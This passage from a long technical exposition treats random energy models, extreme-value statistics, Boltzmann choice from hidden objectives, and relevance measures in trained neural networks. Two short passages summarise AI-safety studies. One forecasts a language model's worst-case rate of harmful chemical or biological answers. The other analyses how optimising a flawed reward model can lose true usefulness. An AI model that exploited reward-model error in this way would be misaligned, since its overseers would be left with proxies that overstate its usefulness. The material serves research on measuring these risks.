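None of these cases is exotic. About 15% of draws have a first gap below 0.1, and 8% have one above 1.5.

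These differences persist in larger systems. Increasing n lowers all the bottom levels together but leaves the gaps between them about the same size, and the shares depend only on the gaps. The free energy per variable converges because it is an energy of order n divided by n, so a difference of 0.6 between two levels becomes negligible. The Boltzmann distribution instead multiplies that difference by β and exponentiates it. The variation in the minimum also explains the power-law tail of Z that Gardner and Derrida calculated. A minimum x below E₀ has probability of about exp(−β_c x) and multiplies Z by about exp(βx).

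*Sample to sample fluctuations in the random energy model* (Derrida and Toulouse, 1985) derives the full distribution of the coincidence chance across draws. Parisi's theory had already predicted such variation for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where valleys of many configurations take the place of single levels. It had also shown that the distribution depends on temperature and magnetic field only through its mean, y, which allowed Derrida and Toulouse to calculate it in the REM, without replicas. The variance is y(1 − y)/3. At β = 2β_c the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.29, the same as for a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A measurement of 0.8 in one trained system is therefore consistent with a predicted average of 0.5.

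Sometimes the unequal shares hardly matter. Levien and GrandPre treat their frozen softmax as if the largest score alone determined its output. This is correct to leading order because the items that share the weight have similar scores. In their 150-dimensional simulation, the largest score should typically be about 40 and the next about 3.5 lower. Averaging over the top few items changes the output by several per cent, and the change becomes negligible in the limit. But we cannot tell from the output alone which item received the most weight, or how much.

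### Testing the law on measured energies

With many independent draws, such as networks trained on separate data sets, the gaps provide the cleanest test. If the law holds, the k-th gap multiplied by k has the same exponential distribution for every k, with a mean of one over the slope. The test does not require an estimate of E₀, but exact symmetries have to be removed first. For example, flipping every spin in a magnet with no external field leaves the energy unchanged, so every level appears twice and half the gaps are zero. Some correlated systems also pass the test, so passing it does not prove that the energies are independent.

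One can also count levels upwards from each draw's own minimum. The number of other levels within r of that minimum, averaged over draws, should be exp(β_c r) − 1. Sabhapandit and Majumdar's *Density of near-extreme events* makes this type of comparison, using maxima, on a 4,000-year reconstruction of summer temperatures in Siberia. It treats blocks of the series as draws and reports satisfactory agreement with the prediction for independent Gaussian values. The test at the larger block size, 1,000 years, is weak because it has only four blocks. Using more than one block size is still useful, because the slope should change with block size. For Gaussian data, the slope should rise from about 2.7 per standard deviation in blocks of 100 to about 3.4 in blocks of 1,000.

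With a single draw, the usual method is to plot the logarithm of each level's rank against its energy and look for a straight line. Neighbouring points on this plot are not independent, so it looks smoother than the data justify. A better way to estimate the slope is to average the distances of the k lowest levels below level k + 1 and take the reciprocal. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√k, or 32% for ten levels.

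Using more levels reduces this error but introduces another from the curvature of the parabola. The neglected quadratic term multiplies the density by exp(−x²/n), which lowers it by 10% at a height x of about √n/3.

| n | Height at which the line is 10% too high | Levels below that height | Relative error of the slope from those levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | about 8 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.2 | about 180 | 7% |

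A million measured energies therefore provide only about eight levels for the fit. The slope should be compared with 2|E₀|/n, which is 1.51 at n = 20, not with the limiting value of 1.67. Using 1.51 in the formula for Y at β = 2β_c gives 0.55 instead of 0.50, close to the finite-size value of 0.54 that Derrida and Mottishaw calculated. This correction is not enough near the transition, because levels up to a height of about 1/(β − β_c) contribute to Z. At β = 1.2β_c that height is 3.0, well beyond the straight part of the plot for 20 variables.

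*Finite-size scaling in extreme statistics* (2007) combines all the slow corrections to the Gumbel law into a function of x/ln M for one Gaussian-like family of tails, where M is the number of draws. A REM with n variables has M = 2^n configurations, so ln M = n ln 2 and corrections of order 1/ln M are of order 1/n.

Extending the line beyond the lowest measured level is even riskier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended such a line to predict how likely a language model is to give dangerous chemical or biological information in response to the worst of many queries. They estimated the probability p of a harmful response to each of 100 to 1,000 queries, converted it to a score −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the log tail of the ten highest scores. They then extrapolated to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts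 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and were more accurate on average than forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

They acknowledge that fitting only ten points makes the forecasts sensitive to the particular queries in the evaluation set, as the 32% error above suggests. The straight-line forecasts were usually too high, with only 34% too low. A tail that curves downwards like a Gaussian would produce this bias, because a line fitted to the measured scores would predict too many extreme ones.

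## Modelling an optimiser whose objective is partly unknown

Someone choosing a city weighs living standards, which an economist can measure, and things the economist never sees, such as a job offer or family ties. The choice can be the best one for that person and still look random to the economist. In *On sampling and modeling complex systems*, Marsili, Mastromatteo and Roudi (2013) use a random energy model to calculate how random such choices look. They find that the choices follow a Boltzmann distribution, although nothing in the system is hot or noisy, and that the number of unseen variables sets the distribution's inverse temperature.

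### A known part and an unseen part

The system has n known binary variables, whose configuration is s, and m unseen ones, whose configuration is t. It chooses the pair that maximises

U(s, t) = u(s) + v(t given s).

The observer knows u but not v, so v is modelled as random, with an independent value for each of the 2^(n+m) pairs. The energy of configuration s is −u(s). The observer predicts that the system will choose s₀, the configuration with the largest u. The system chooses s*, the known half of the best pair.

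Once v is fixed, so is s*, so the randomness is in which v a particular system has. In one example from Marsili and colleagues, s is the part of a protein's amino acid sequence that performs its function and t is the rest of the chain, which may have evolved to cope with conditions in a particular cell. Each protein in a database is then the solution of a separate optimisation, with the same u and its own v.

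### From a maximum to a Boltzmann distribution

For any given s, the system will use the best t available. It therefore compares the configurations by u(s) + V(s), where V(s) is the largest of the 2^m values of v for that s.

Suppose that v exceeds x with probability exp(−x^γ). V(s) is a maximum of many independent draws, so it follows the Gumbel law:

V(s) ≈ a + η(s)/β.

Here a = (m ln 2)^(1/γ) is the typical maximum, β is the slope of the log density of v at that point, and η(s) is a standard Gumbel variable, which is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Since a is the same for every s, it cancels from the comparison, and the system chooses the s with the largest βu(s) + η(s).

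To find the probability that s wins, let y = exp(−η(s)), which has density exp(−y). A rival s′ loses to s with probability exp(−y exp(β[u(s′) − u(s)])). Multiplying these probabilities for all the rivals and integrating over y gives

P(s* = s) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−y Σ exp(β[u(s′) − u(s)])) dy = exp(βu(s))/Z,

where the sum runs over all configurations s′, including s itself, and Z = Σ exp(βu(s′)). This is the Boltzmann distribution. In the example with eight configurations, an observer at β = 2 would see 101 in 76% of systems, and 001 and 100 in about 10% each, even though every one of those systems had found its exact optimum.

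Marsili and colleagues point out that the same formula follows from choosing the most spread-out distribution with a given average u. That argument leaves β as a free parameter, whereas the Gumbel argument predicts it.

### Economists and samplers assume the Gumbel noise

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the same formula for human choices in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden later derived it from utility maximisation. In McFadden's version, the multinomial logit model, each option has a known utility plus a Gumbel random term. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) describes the Gumbel distribution as chosen "essentially for reasons of analytical convenience". By 1983 the formula had also been derived as a limit for people who search through many random options, but the usual model assumes the Gumbel distribution.

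The assumption matters more as the number of options grows. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) compares the Gumbel distribution with its mirror image, which has its long tail towards low values. With two options, both give the same choice probabilities, because the difference between two Gumbel variables is symmetric. With three options, if one scores 2 and the others score 0, the first wins 79% of the time with Gumbel noise and 82% with mirrored noise. In the known-plus-unseen model, the noise takes the Gumbel form because the system picks the best t. If an opponent picked the worst t for every s, the mirrored form would apply.

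Machine learning uses the same equivalence to sample from the Boltzmann distribution. Finding the most probable configuration can be much easier than sampling directly, so one adds Gumbel noise to the score of every configuration and takes the highest-scoring one as the sample. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) restates the proof. The method is exact for any finite set, but it needs a separate noise term for each configuration. Dividing an image of only 100 pixels into foreground and background would require 2^100 terms. For this task, *High Dimensional Inference with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* (Hazan, Orabona and colleagues, 2016) uses a number of noise terms proportional to the number of pixels, and shows how to build an exact sampler from the average maxima of problems perturbed in this way.

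Hazan and colleagues also prove that the entropy of the Boltzmann distribution equals the average noise of the winning configuration minus the mean of the noise. So the less predictable an optimiser's choice is, the more it depends on chance in the unseen part of the objective. In the eight-configuration example at β = 2, the entropy is 0.82, so the winner's V is on average 0.82/2 = 0.41 higher than an ordinary configuration's.

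### Why more unseen variables can make behaviour more predictable

Marsili gives the inverse temperature for any tail exponent:

β = γ(m ln 2)^(1−1/γ).

With 100 unseen variables, m ln 2 = 69.3, and the three kinds of tail give very different results.

| γ | Typical V(s) | Standard deviation of V(s) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.077 | 16.65 |
| 1 | 69 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4,800 | 178 | 0.0072 |

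For γ = 2, every s gets a bonus of about 8.3 from its best t, give or take 0.077. Because the bonuses are nearly equal, small differences in u decide the choice. If two configurations differ by 0.1 in u, the system chooses the better one 63% of the time with 10 unseen variables, 84% with 100 and 99.5% with 1,000. Adding unseen variables gives each s more possible values of t, and the best of many thin-tailed draws varies less as the number of draws grows.

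When γ = 1/2, a few exceptional values of v dominate, and more draws make the bonuses more unequal. β falls as 1/m, and a difference of 0.1 in u is irrelevant. When γ = 1, the spread of the bonuses doesn't depend on m.

The 2013 paper uses Gaussian values with variance 1, whereas the formula here has variance 1/2 at γ = 2. The paper's β for m = 100 is therefore 11.8 instead of 16.65. The paper's general formula also lacks the factor γ.

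The gain in predictability depends on the assumption that the distribution of v stays the same as m grows. In the basic random energy model, the variance grows with the number of variables, and the slope at the edge stays at 1.67. If v had variance m/2, β would be 1.67 for any number of unseen variables, so adding more would not help the observer. The claim therefore holds if the total influence of the unseen variables is limited, however many there are, but fails if each new variable adds an independent contribution to the objective.

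More generally, stretching v by a factor D divides β by D. In *A random energy approach to deep learning*, Xie and Marsili (2021) write β as D*/D, where D* is the value of D at which a Boltzmann distribution over the unseen variables at inverse temperature 1 would freeze.

### The predictability threshold

To find how many known variables the observer's model can contain before its prediction fails, suppose that u, like v, is a set of independent Gaussian draws. Let the variance be 1/2 for v and σ²/2 for u, so that σ is the ratio of u's standard deviation to v's.

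The 2^n values of u form a random energy model, which freezes when the inverse temperature reaches 2√(n ln 2)/σ. The unseen variables supply β = 2√(m ln 2). The distribution of s* is therefore frozen, with a few configurations holding almost all the probability, if m > n/σ². In terms of the known fraction of all the variables, the condition is

n/(n + m) < σ²/(1 + σ²).

If the two parts vary equally, σ = 1 and the observer can model at most half of the variables. If u varies half as much as v, the limit is one fifth, or at most 25 known variables for every 100 unseen ones.

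Knowing more variables makes predictions worse here because the comparison holds σ fixed, so extra known variables add alternatives to s₀ without making u more important. Measuring an influential new variable would also move some of the variation from v to u, which raises σ. The result also depends on the scaling. If u had variance nσ²/2 and v had variance m/2, the same calculation would give the condition σ > 1, regardless of the known fraction.

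Just beyond the threshold, the system's choice is less predictable than Marsili and colleagues suggest. They describe a sharp change there, from almost no chance that s* = s₀ to near certainty. In a frozen random energy model, the probabilities of the different choices follow the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, so two systems with the same u and separate draws of v make the same choice with probability 1 − σ_c/σ, where σ_c = √(n/m) is the critical value. At twice the critical value, they agree only half the time. The observer can narrow the choice down to a few configurations but often can't tell which of them the system will choose.

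### The phase diagram for other tails

Marsili extends the model to any γ by giving u the same kind of tail as v, stretched by a factor Δ. The number of configurations with u(s) above x is then 2^n exp(−(x/Δ)^γ), and the largest u is u₀ = Δ(n ln 2)^(1/γ).

| Tail exponent | Frozen, so largely predictable, when | Entropy per known variable at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 | m/n > Δ^(−γ/(γ−1)) | Falls continuously to 0 |
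| γ = 1 | Δ > 1, for any m | Jumps between ln 2 and 0 |
| γ < 1 | m/n < (γΔ)^(γ/(1−γ)) | Jumps between ln 2 and 0 |

For γ above 1, the entropy curve bends downwards like the parabola of the basic model, and the tangent construction works as before. Freezing occurs when β exceeds the slope at the end of the curve, γ(n ln 2)^(1−1/γ)/Δ. Setting γ = 2 and Δ = σ recovers the Gaussian threshold.

For γ below 1 the curve is convex, so a straight line can touch it from above only at its ends. The system either chooses among nearly all 2^n configurations, with u close to 0, or takes one of the few with u close to u₀. The second happens if βu₀ exceeds n ln 2. Since β now falls as m rises, enlarging the unseen part destroys predictability. The formula also gives a probability of 1 − γ that two systems agree as soon as the distribution freezes, whereas for γ above 1 this probability rises gradually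 from zero. Bouchaud and Mézard had found both kinds of transition in the random energy model, which has no unseen variables.

At γ = 1 the entropy curve is a straight line. Both β and the slope are independent of size, so m has no effect on the transition. At Δ = 1 the falling number of configurations exactly offsets their rising probability, and u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and n ln 2. For 100 known variables, that is anywhere from 0 to 69. Marsili's interest in the model comes from this case, which may describe efficient representations of data. (The introduction to the 2019 paper assigns both of the other regimes to γ > 1. The second should be γ < 1, as in its abstract.)

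The boundary for γ below 1 is only approximate when n and m are similar. Bouchaud and Mézard note that the Gumbel law holds only for deviations comparable with its own width, but the largest η among 2^n configurations is about n ln 2, which equals m ln 2 if n = m. Counting pairs directly avoids the problem. The best pair containing s₀ scores Δ(n ln 2)^(1/γ) + (m ln 2)^(1/γ), while the best pair with an ordinary u scores ((n + m) ln 2)^(1/γ). For γ = 1/2 and Δ = 4, this puts the boundary at m = 1.5n, whereas the table gives m = 2n. The ratio of the two estimates approaches 1 when m is much larger than n.

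The same count leaves the boundary unchanged for γ above 1 but gives a different entropy on the unpredictable side. With Gaussian values, σ = 1 and three known variables for every unseen one, the Boltzmann formula gives an entropy of (2/3) n ln 2, while the direct count gives (1/3) n ln 2. The formula is most reliable when the known part is small or already frozen.

### Testing the assumptions

The derivation holds for any u, random or not, and the phase diagram depends only on how many configurations have each value of u. Marsili constructs a smooth u with the required counts, whose value depends only on how many variables differ from s₀. The assumptions that need testing are about the optimiser, about v, and about how the tails of u and v compare.

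No real system searches 2^100 settings of its unseen variables for every s. Suppose the system tries K random settings for each s and takes the best. Then ln K replaces m ln 2 in the formula for β, and the choices still follow a Boltzmann distribution. With K = 1,000,000 and γ = 2, β is 7.4 instead of 16.65. An observer who estimates β from behaviour may therefore be measuring how many settings the system tries rather than how many unseen variables it has. Failing to compare all the values of s is more serious, because the choice then also depends on where the search started.

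Marsili and colleagues justify treating the values of v as independent by the observer's ignorance, since any known dependence would be information about the unseen part. But correlations can exist without the observer knowing about them. If v depended only on t, the same t would be best for every s, and the system would always choose s₀. If v depended only on s, there would be no maximisation over t, and the noise would keep the distribution of v. The Boltzmann formula still holds when the dependence is weak, but not when particular configurations are strongly dependent. For example, if A and B have equal u, each is chosen half of the time. If we add a configuration C with the same u as B and the same v for every t, A should still be chosen half of the time, but the formula gives it a probability of one third.

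Economists have a more general formula for such cases, the cross-nested logit model, in which an option can belong to several groups and options that share a group have correlated random terms. *Choice Probability Generating Functions* (Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire, 2012) shows that it can approximate the choice probabilities of any model that adds random terms to known utilities. However, the modeller must find the groups, which isn't necessary when the random terms are independent.

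The derivation in the 2013 paper also assumes that every moment of v is finite. This rules out power-law tails, for which the differences between the V(s) grow exponentially with m and make u irrelevant. Bounded distributions satisfy the assumption but give a Weibull law instead of a Gumbel one. For example, if v is uniform between 0 and 1, every V(s) is within about 2^(−m) of 1, and the system chooses s₀ unless u is almost exactly as large for some other s.

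The phase diagram holds only when the tails of u and v have the same exponent. *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference* (Marsili and Roudi, 2022) shows that if u has the smaller exponent, and so the heavier tail, the system's choice freezes near s₀ in the limit of large n and m. If v has the smaller exponent, the choice spreads over almost all configurations. With 100 variables of each kind and no stretching, γ = 1 for u and γ = 2 for v give βu₀ ≈ 1,150, far above the n ln 2 ≈ 69 needed for the choice to freeze. Swapping the exponents reduces βu₀ to 8.3.

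Developers often train a language model to maximise the reward that a second model, fitted to people's judgements, assigns to its answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write this reward as true usefulness plus an error, which play the roles of u and v. They prove that if the two are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting answers with ever higher rewards brings average usefulness back to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without limit.

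Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies by having Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, score 16,000 outputs from a language model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, but scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take thin-tailed rewards as strong evidence of thin-tailed errors, and acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

### Can an observer learn a heavy-tailed objective?

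Marsili argues that objectives with γ below 1 are unlearnable. In the argument, an observer starts with a distribution p₀(s) and measures the average of some quantity q(s). If the result is unexpected, the observer switches to the distribution that reproduces the measured average with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p₀, which is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. This distribution is proportional to p₀(s) exp(gq(s)), with g adjusted to fit the measurement. When the tail of q falls as exp(−x^γ) with γ below 1, the normalising sum is infinite for every positive g, so the update does not exist.

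Strictly speaking, this can't happen with a finite number of configurations, because q then has a largest value. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about heavy tails in language models, whose inputs have limited length. Some of the difficulty remains, since they also prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, one can raise the average as far as one likes with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

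If γ = 1/2 and the measured average is 1 higher than expected, the observer could explain the excess by giving values near 10,000 a probability of 1 in 10,000. This update has a divergence of about 0.009. Using values near a million, with a probability of one in a million, reduces the divergence to about 0.001. The observer therefore learns almost nothing about ordinary configurations from the measurement. With γ = 2, the first explanation has a divergence of roughly 10,000, so the update with the smallest divergence has to shift the ordinary values instead.

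This is an obstacle to learning from averages, but it does not rule out learning altogether. Marsili acknowledges that the observer could measure a small power of q instead. For γ = 1/2, the square root of q has an exponential tail, so the update exists for small enough g.

The observer could also estimate u by counting choices. Marsili and colleagues show that the logarithm of how often the system chooses s, divided by β, estimates u(s) up to a constant. With γ = 1/2 and 100 unseen variables, a difference of 100 in u makes one configuration about twice as frequent as another, which a hundred or so choices between the two would usually reveal. With 20 known variables and Δ = 1, the choices spread over about a million configurations, so the observer would need around 100 million choices to see each configuration 100 times. That is a large sample, but it would recover the large differences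 in u across the whole objective. With γ = 2 and the same numbers of variables, the distribution is frozen, and the system keeps making the same few choices. The observer soon learns which configurations are best, but a sample of the same size contains almost no information about u for most of the others.

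## Fitting the model to the internal states of trained networks

An observer can estimate an objective by counting how often a system makes each choice, and the same count over many inputs gives the probability p(s) of each hidden state s in a neural network. As before, the energy of a state is

E(s) = −ln p(s),

so the Boltzmann distribution at β = 1 is p(s) itself. Marsili and several coauthors argue that training leaves these energies close to the freezing transition of a random energy model. Their evidence comes mostly from small networks of binary units, and some of it would turn out the same whether or not they are right.

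### Information and noise in a hidden layer

The average energy of a layer is the entropy of its states, H[s]. It measures how much information the state carries, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Marsili and Roudi call it the resolution and split it into two parts:

H[s] = H[E] + H[s|E].

The relevance, H[E], is the entropy of the distribution of energies. The remainder, H[s|E], is the information still missing about the state once its energy is known. It equals the average of ln W(E), where W(E) is the number of states with energy E. Both entropies are easy to calculate for this made-up layer with 15 states.

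| Energy | Number of states | Probability of each | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2.08 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2.77 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3.47 | 8 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

The resolution is 2.43 nats. The four energies are equally likely, so the relevance is ln 4 = 1.39, and the remaining 1.04 nats are H[s|E]. A layer with 11 equally likely states has almost the same resolution, 2.40, but a relevance of zero.

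Marsili treats H[s|E] as noise because of a theorem about simple random sources. If a source produces many independent symbols, its typical outputs all have about the same probability. Two outputs with very different probabilities therefore can't both be typical of the same source and must differ in some relevant way, while outputs with equal probabilities may differ only by chance.

The weak point of the argument is that equally common states may differ in something important. Suppose a layer had ten states, one for each digit, and all ten digits were equally common. The state would identify the digit perfectly, yet the relevance would be zero.

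The relevance, H[E], is therefore better understood as a lower bound on the information that a machine's state carries about the extracted features. Duranthon, Marsili and Xie (2019) derive this bound in *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* by assuming that states with the same features have the same probability. The energy is then a function of the features, so the state must carry at least H[E] nats of information about them. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose and that a machine with low relevance may still be efficient.

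### Why the ideal density of states is exponential

If H[s|E] is noise, the best representation has as little of it as possible for a given resolution. Marsili and Roudi solve this problem for states that come in classes, with W_c states of energy E_c in class c. The noise is the sum of W_c exp(−E_c) ln W_c over the classes. They minimise it while holding the resolution and the total probability fixed, using Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative with respect to E_c to zero gives

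ln W_c = μE_c + constant,

where μ is the multiplier for the resolution. The density of states is therefore exponential, W(E) ∝ exp(μE), across the whole spectrum and not just at the bottom. Marsili calls a system with this property an optimal learning machine. (The 2019 paper uses ln p instead of −ln p, so its density falls where this one rises, and it writes ν for μ.)

The slope μ is also the number of nats of noise removed when the resolution falls by one nat. The relevance then changes by μ − 1 nats, so compression increases it while μ is above 1 and reduces it when μ is below 1. The relevance is highest at μ = 1, where every energy is equally likely, as in the 15-state example.

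Even then, relevance is a small part of the information. With 22 binary units, μ = 1 and energies sorted into bins of width 1, the formulas of Duranthon and colleagues give a resolution of about 9.1 nats and a relevance of 2.9. The ideal resolution grows in proportion to the number of units, but the relevance grows only as the logarithm of that number.

### Zipf's law and criticality

Under Zipf's law, best known from word counts, the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If W(E) ∝ exp(μE), the number of states with energy below E also grows as exp(μE). This number is the rank r of a state at energy E, so the state's probability, exp(−E), falls with rank as r^(−1/μ), and μ = 1 gives Zipf's law. In a sample, the number of states that occur exactly k times falls as k^(−1−μ), or k^(−2) under Zipf's law.

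An exponential density with slope μ freezes at β = μ. A network has β = 1 by definition, so it is at the transition only if μ = 1. In *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010), Mora and Bialek called Zipf's law a signature of criticality because, when entropy is linear in energy, its second derivative is zero and the textbook formula gives an infinite specific heat. Marsili and Roudi object that this is true of a straight line of any slope. The specific heat calculated from the Boltzmann distribution instead peaks at β = μ, so a straight line indicates criticality at β = 1 only if its slope is 1.

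Small samples also make the line look straighter than it is. Marsili and colleagues note that a sample of M observations limits the range of both energy and entropy to ln M, and they call the linear relation "not surprising" for this reason. With 60,000 images, a state that occurs once has an estimated energy of 11.0 nats, the maximum for any observed state, so the plot covers at most 11 nats however many states the layer has.

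### Matching a layer to a random energy model

Xie and Marsili compared random energy models with two kinds of network, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of binary hidden units, each connected to the visible units that hold an image. Training adjusts the connections until the machine generates images like those in the data. A deep belief network is a stack of such layers. They used two data sets, MNIST, which contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains the same number of clothing images in the same format.

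Their deep belief network had layers of 500, 250, 120, 60, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units, and they trained it for 64 passes through the data. They then did the following for each layer:

1. Show the network each image and find the most probable state of the layer, called the clamped state.
2. Count how many images lead to each state, and calculate the entropy of these frequencies.
3. Take a REM with as many binary variables as the layer has units, at β = 1, whose energies have tail exponent γ and a stretch Δ. Adjust Δ until the entropy of the REM equals that of the layer.
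4. Compare Δ with Δ* = γ(n ln 2)^(1−1/γ), the value at which the REM freezes.

Increasing Δ spreads the energies out, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. For γ = 2, Δ/√n is the inverse temperature in the basic model's convention, and Δ*/√n is the familiar 2√(ln 2).

In the trained network, the entropy fell steadily with depth, from near ln 60,000 to near zero. For layers of 25, 20 and 15 units, the fitted Δ quickly approached Δ*, the value at which the specific heat of a REM peaks, for both γ = 1 and γ = 2. The fitted Δ was also near Δ* for the other layers and the restricted Boltzmann machines.

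As controls, Xie and Marsili used the same network before training, with random weights, and a network trained on images with shuffled pixels. Shuffling leaves little structure except how bright each image is. In both controls, the entropy of most layers was close to either its maximum or zero, and the fitted Δ was often far from Δ*.

### What the match can show

For any entropy, some value of Δ fits. The fit adjusts one parameter to match one number, so no data remain to test whether the REM is a good description of the layer. For γ = 2 and large n, the fit amounts to rewriting the entropy as

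Δ/Δ* = √(1 − H[s]/(n ln 2)).

This ratio is close to 1 whenever the entropy is a small fraction of its maximum, n ln 2. With 60,000 images, the measured entropy cannot exceed ln 60,000 = 11.0, so the ratio is always near 1 for a wide layer.

| Units | Maximum entropy of the layer | Maximum measurable entropy | Smallest possible Δ/Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 346.6 | 11.0 | 0.98 |
| 250 | 173.3 | 11.0 | 0.97 |
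| 120 | 83.2 | 11.0 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 41.6 | 11.0 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |

A layer of 500 units looks nearly critical even if every image produces a different state. Xie and Marsili concede this for layers of about 100 units or more, where even untrained networks give Δ ≈ Δ*. The same problem affects their restricted Boltzmann machines, which had between 70 and 300 units in the comparison with γ = 2. The ratio therefore could not have been below 0.88, whatever the machines had learned.

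The agreement between different values of γ is also weaker evidence than it seems. For general γ, the square root in the formula becomes the power (γ − 1)/γ, which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. A layer at half its maximum entropy has a ratio of 0.71 for γ = 2 but 0.94 for γ = 1.1. In the limit γ = 1, a large layer fits the transition at almost any entropy.

The informative layers have roughly 15 to 60 units. In these layers, the trained network differs from both controls, and sample size can't explain the difference because all three used the same number of images. But one can describe this result without a REM. Trained layers sort the images into an intermediate number of groups, whereas the control layers mostly separate either nearly all of the images or hardly any.

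### A machine small enough to list every state

A restricted Boltzmann machine with 22 hidden units has 4,194,304 hidden states, few enough to calculate the probability of each one. Xie and Marsili trained such a machine on MNIST and examined the distribution proportional to p(s)^β at different values of β. Other researchers had proposed that a system is critical if its specific heat, the variance of βE, peaks at β = 1. In this machine, the specific heat peaked at β ≈ 2.23, while the relevance was highest close to β = 1.

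Xie and Marsili conclude that relevance is the better indicator of the transition. Near β = 2.23, the energy distribution has two separate peaks, one for the lowest state and one for most of the others. This makes the variance large even though most energies between the peaks are missing. They compare the change to mode collapse, in which a generative network produces only a few kinds of output.

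The result is still evidence against the REM as a description of this machine. In a REM, the specific heat peaks near the freezing transition, and Xie and Marsili used that peak to locate the transition for the smaller layers. Taken literally, a peak at 2.23 would put the machine well on the unfrozen side of the transition, at Δ/Δ* = 1/2.23 ≈ 0.45.

The gap between the lowest level and the next is also too large. Xie and Marsili report a gap of about 10. In a REM at its transition with β = 1, this gap has an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1, so a gap of at least 10 would occur about once in 20,000 draws. If the reported gap already includes the factor of 2.23, the original gap is 4.5 and the chance is about 1 in 90. Either way, this machine's most common state is much more common than expected in a critical REM.

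### How far the data's influence reaches

Xie and Marsili also give a theoretical reason why layers should be near the transition, based on the model of an optimiser with known and unseen variables. For a given image, the clamped state of a layer is the s that maximises ln p(s) + V(s). Here V(s) is the largest log-probability with which the layers below can connect s to the image. So ln p(s) takes the place of the known objective, and V(s) that of the best unseen contribution. If the values behind V(s) are independent random draws with stretched exponential tails, the Gumbel argument gives

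q(s) = p(s)^β/Z,

where q(s) is the fraction of images with clamped state s. The value of β depends on the layers below, and it equals 1 only if they are at their own freezing transition.

If p(s) makes one state ten times as probable as another, about 3.2 times as many images lead to the first state at β = 1/2, and a hundred times as many at β = 2. The network generates an image by drawing a state from p(s) and passing it down to the visible units, so a mismatch between p and q distorts the images. If β is below 1, p is more sharply peaked than q, and the network generates mostly the most common patterns. If β is above 1, p is flatter than q, and the network generates too many patterns that are rare in the data. Xie and Marsili associate the first case with deep layers and the second with shallow ones. Their text prints β < 1 for both cases, but the second should be β > 1.

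They conclude that deep layers can depend on the data only if each layer is near the transition. The derivation supports a narrower claim, that p and q agree only at β = 1. At β = 0.8 the image still determines the state, and q has more entropy than p. The image stops influencing the state only when β is so large that nearly every image leads to the same state. Good training should bring p and q together anyway, because the network has to reproduce the distribution of its data. Finding β near 1 in a trained network would therefore be weak evidence that V(s) behaves like independent draws.

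### Other measurements of relevance

The relevance hypothesis does not depend on the REM and has more direct support. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (Song, Marsili and Jo, 2017) reports that the frequencies of clamped states in deep networks follow power laws, and that the relevance is high for the given resolution. The layer that follows Zipf's law is also the best at generating the training patterns. Marsili and Roudi report the same qualitative pattern in variational autoencoders, convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, but not after training on data without structure. The theory predicts the exponent well near μ = 1, but overestimates it for shallow layers and underestimates it for deep ones.

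Duranthon and colleagues followed the complete energy spectrum of small restricted Boltzmann machines during training. In a machine with 22 hidden units, the range of energies kept widening over 300 passes through the data, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the density of states was approximately exponential only early on, after 1 and 10 passes, and it departed from that form later. The exponential density was therefore a stage of training in this machine, not its end point. (They used batches of 1,000 images to make the path less noisy, and say that batches of about 10 train better.)

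They also compared seven classes of model with five interacting hidden spins on the votes of nine US Supreme Court judges in 895 cases and on 3 × 3 patches of MNIST images. The class with the highest relevance fitted both data sets best over a wide range of resolutions. But it had the highest stochastic complexity, a measure of how many different distributions a model can represent, so its success may simply reflect greater flexibility.

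Relevance can fail to detect any of what a machine learns. A machine with Gaussian hidden units learns the means and correlations of its data, but the shape of its energy distribution never changes, so its relevance stays constant during training. Duranthon and colleagues take this as evidence that such a machine learns nothing about the data beyond those parameters, and they show that it generates poor digits.

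These measurements are difficult to apply to a large modern network because its layers have thousands of real-valued units, and practically every input produces a new state. Each state is then observed only once, so the entropy is ln M and the frequencies do not vary, whether or not the network has learned anything. One would first have to group similar states, and the result would depend on the grouping. Words repeat often enough to avoid this problem, and *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) applies resolution and relevance to word frequencies. It measures relevance by the entropy of the observed frequencies, and finds that as resolution falls from its maximum, relevance rises by μ bits for each bit of resolution lost.

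### Hidden variables also produce Zipf's law

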